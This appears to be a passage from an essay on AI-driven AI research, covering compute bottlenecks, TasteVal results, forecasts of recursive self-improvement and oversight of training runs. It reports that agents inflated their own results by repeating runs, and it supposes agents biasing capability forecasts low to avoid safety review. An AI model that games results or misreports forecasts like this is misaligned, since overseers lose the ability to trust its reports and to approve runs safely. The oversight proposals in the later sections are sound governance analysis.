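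That correction removes about a quarter of the growth, measured in logarithms, so it would turn an explosion into a slowdown only if the uncorrected $r$ were between 1 and about 1.3. Davidson asks companies to publish the data needed to do this calculation with actual figures.

Barnett's results don't fully support either view. The conclusion about caps suggests that researchers can find many useful ideas without much compute. But the compute required for innovations that took significant resources doubled every year. If that continues, a fixed set of computers can support half as many such projects each year as the year before. The doubling may have happened only because researchers had more compute to use.

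In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that improving AI has diminishing returns at every step. Naam tentatively estimates that today's feedback loop, in which AI helps improve AI, is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. At OpenAI, token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, or about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens. Naam also argues that running many agents in parallel increases speed more than the ability to solve harder problems.

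The number of experiments is a crude measure because agents may have made each one more useful. If a shortage of compute limited the number, it is evidence of a compute bottleneck, not weak agents. Either a bottleneck or weak agents would be evidence against a fast explosion on fixed hardware. Kaplan, who stresses algorithmic progress, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

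Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that agents working only with small runs could make steady progress through the many changes that keep their value at every scale. But unless they get much better at extrapolating, they could still miss the largest gains, which grew with compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the data behind the whole debate as less reliable than most people realise and calls for experiments.

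### Putting TasteVal into the forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn explored what their TasteVal results would imply for the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might speed up its own development. One of its scenarios is a "taste-only singularity", in which better research judgement alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. The simulation assumed that this judgement doubles about every 8 points on the ECI. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has recently doubled every 4.6 ECI points.

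With that number, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the recent trend continues and that the skills TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve equally fast. They take every other simulation setting from one forecaster. They also assume that progress on tasks with one GPU and quick scoring carries over to frontier research, and much of the compute dispute is about whether it does.

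The statistics are also weak, because the 95% interval for the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes the 8 that the simulation already used. The jump to 88% is better evidence that the model is sensitive to this number than that the old number was wrong.

A second calculation uses the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which progress sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by about 17%. The paper's estimate from reported gains was about 9%. Adding better experiment design from TasteVal could raise this enough under most of the paper's range of assumptions, but only in a fully automated laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments made up more than about 30% of spending.

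Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' official submissions and found no component absent from the literature. This is consistent with Naam's doubts about conceptual breakthroughs, but the human experts' submissions contained no new components either.

### Whether better extrapolation makes AI safer

Without good forecasts, developers can only find out what a larger model can do by training it. Better forecasts would give them time to prepare. If a developer knew months ahead that a model would probably be able to break into well-defended networks, it could first build tests for that ability and strengthen its security, or decide not to train the model. Regulators could also require a forecast before a run and compare it with the result.

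Better forecasts also make development faster. The Chinchilla advice on model size, for example, let developers train stronger models with the same compute. An agent that could extrapolate reliably would need fewer large runs to find the next improvement. More progress would then happen in small experiments, which are harder for regulators to see.

Whether better forecasts do more to speed up development or to improve safety warnings probably depends on what people learn to predict. Forecasts of loss and rankings of methods mainly help developers use compute well, and are little help in estimating the upper limit of capability. Forecasts of a model's dangerous skills after all stages of training would do more for safety, as would realistic uncertainty ranges. But developers have the strongest commercial incentive to predict loss and rankings, which are easier to predict and save money immediately.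 Without deliberate work on the forecasts that matter more for safety, better extrapolation will probably speed up development more than it improves warnings.

### Who commits the compute

If one agent proposes a run, forecasts its result and summarises the pilot runs, a single mistake or bias can affect all three. Owen and Bye found that agents inflated their own results by repeating runs. A bias towards low capability forecasts would be harder to notice and could let a run go ahead without a safety review.

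Kaplan says developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. According to Air Street Press, people at Anthropic still decide on the big training runs. Their approval is a weak safeguard if they see only the agent's summary, so they also need the logs and an independent refit.

Agents can reasonably start pilot runs within a fixed budget. The budget should limit total compute as well as the size of each run, because a hundred runs at 1% of the target run's compute use as much compute as the target run. Anything above that budget should need approval from both a person responsible for the money and a person responsible for the safeguards. The person responsible for safeguards should plan for the strongest model consistent with the evidence, including gains from later training.

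Both of these people work for the developer, which may be racing its competitors. Amodei and Kaplan each propose placing outside evaluators inside the companies, and Anthropic has begun working with some. To judge a large run, these evaluators would need to see the forecast before the run starts.

They would also need to know that no large run is missing from the records. Under the full version of the reallocation proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), companies log the GPU-hours of every workload, along with details such as the user and the model. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could limit the error in these logs to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. For a company with enough computers, 6% of its GPU-hours could still be enough for a significant training run.

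The person responsible for safeguards should be able to pause a run as well as approve it. If the loss falls well below the predicted range partway through, they should be able to stop training until someone has tested the latest checkpoint, even when the booked hardware costs money every day it sits idle.
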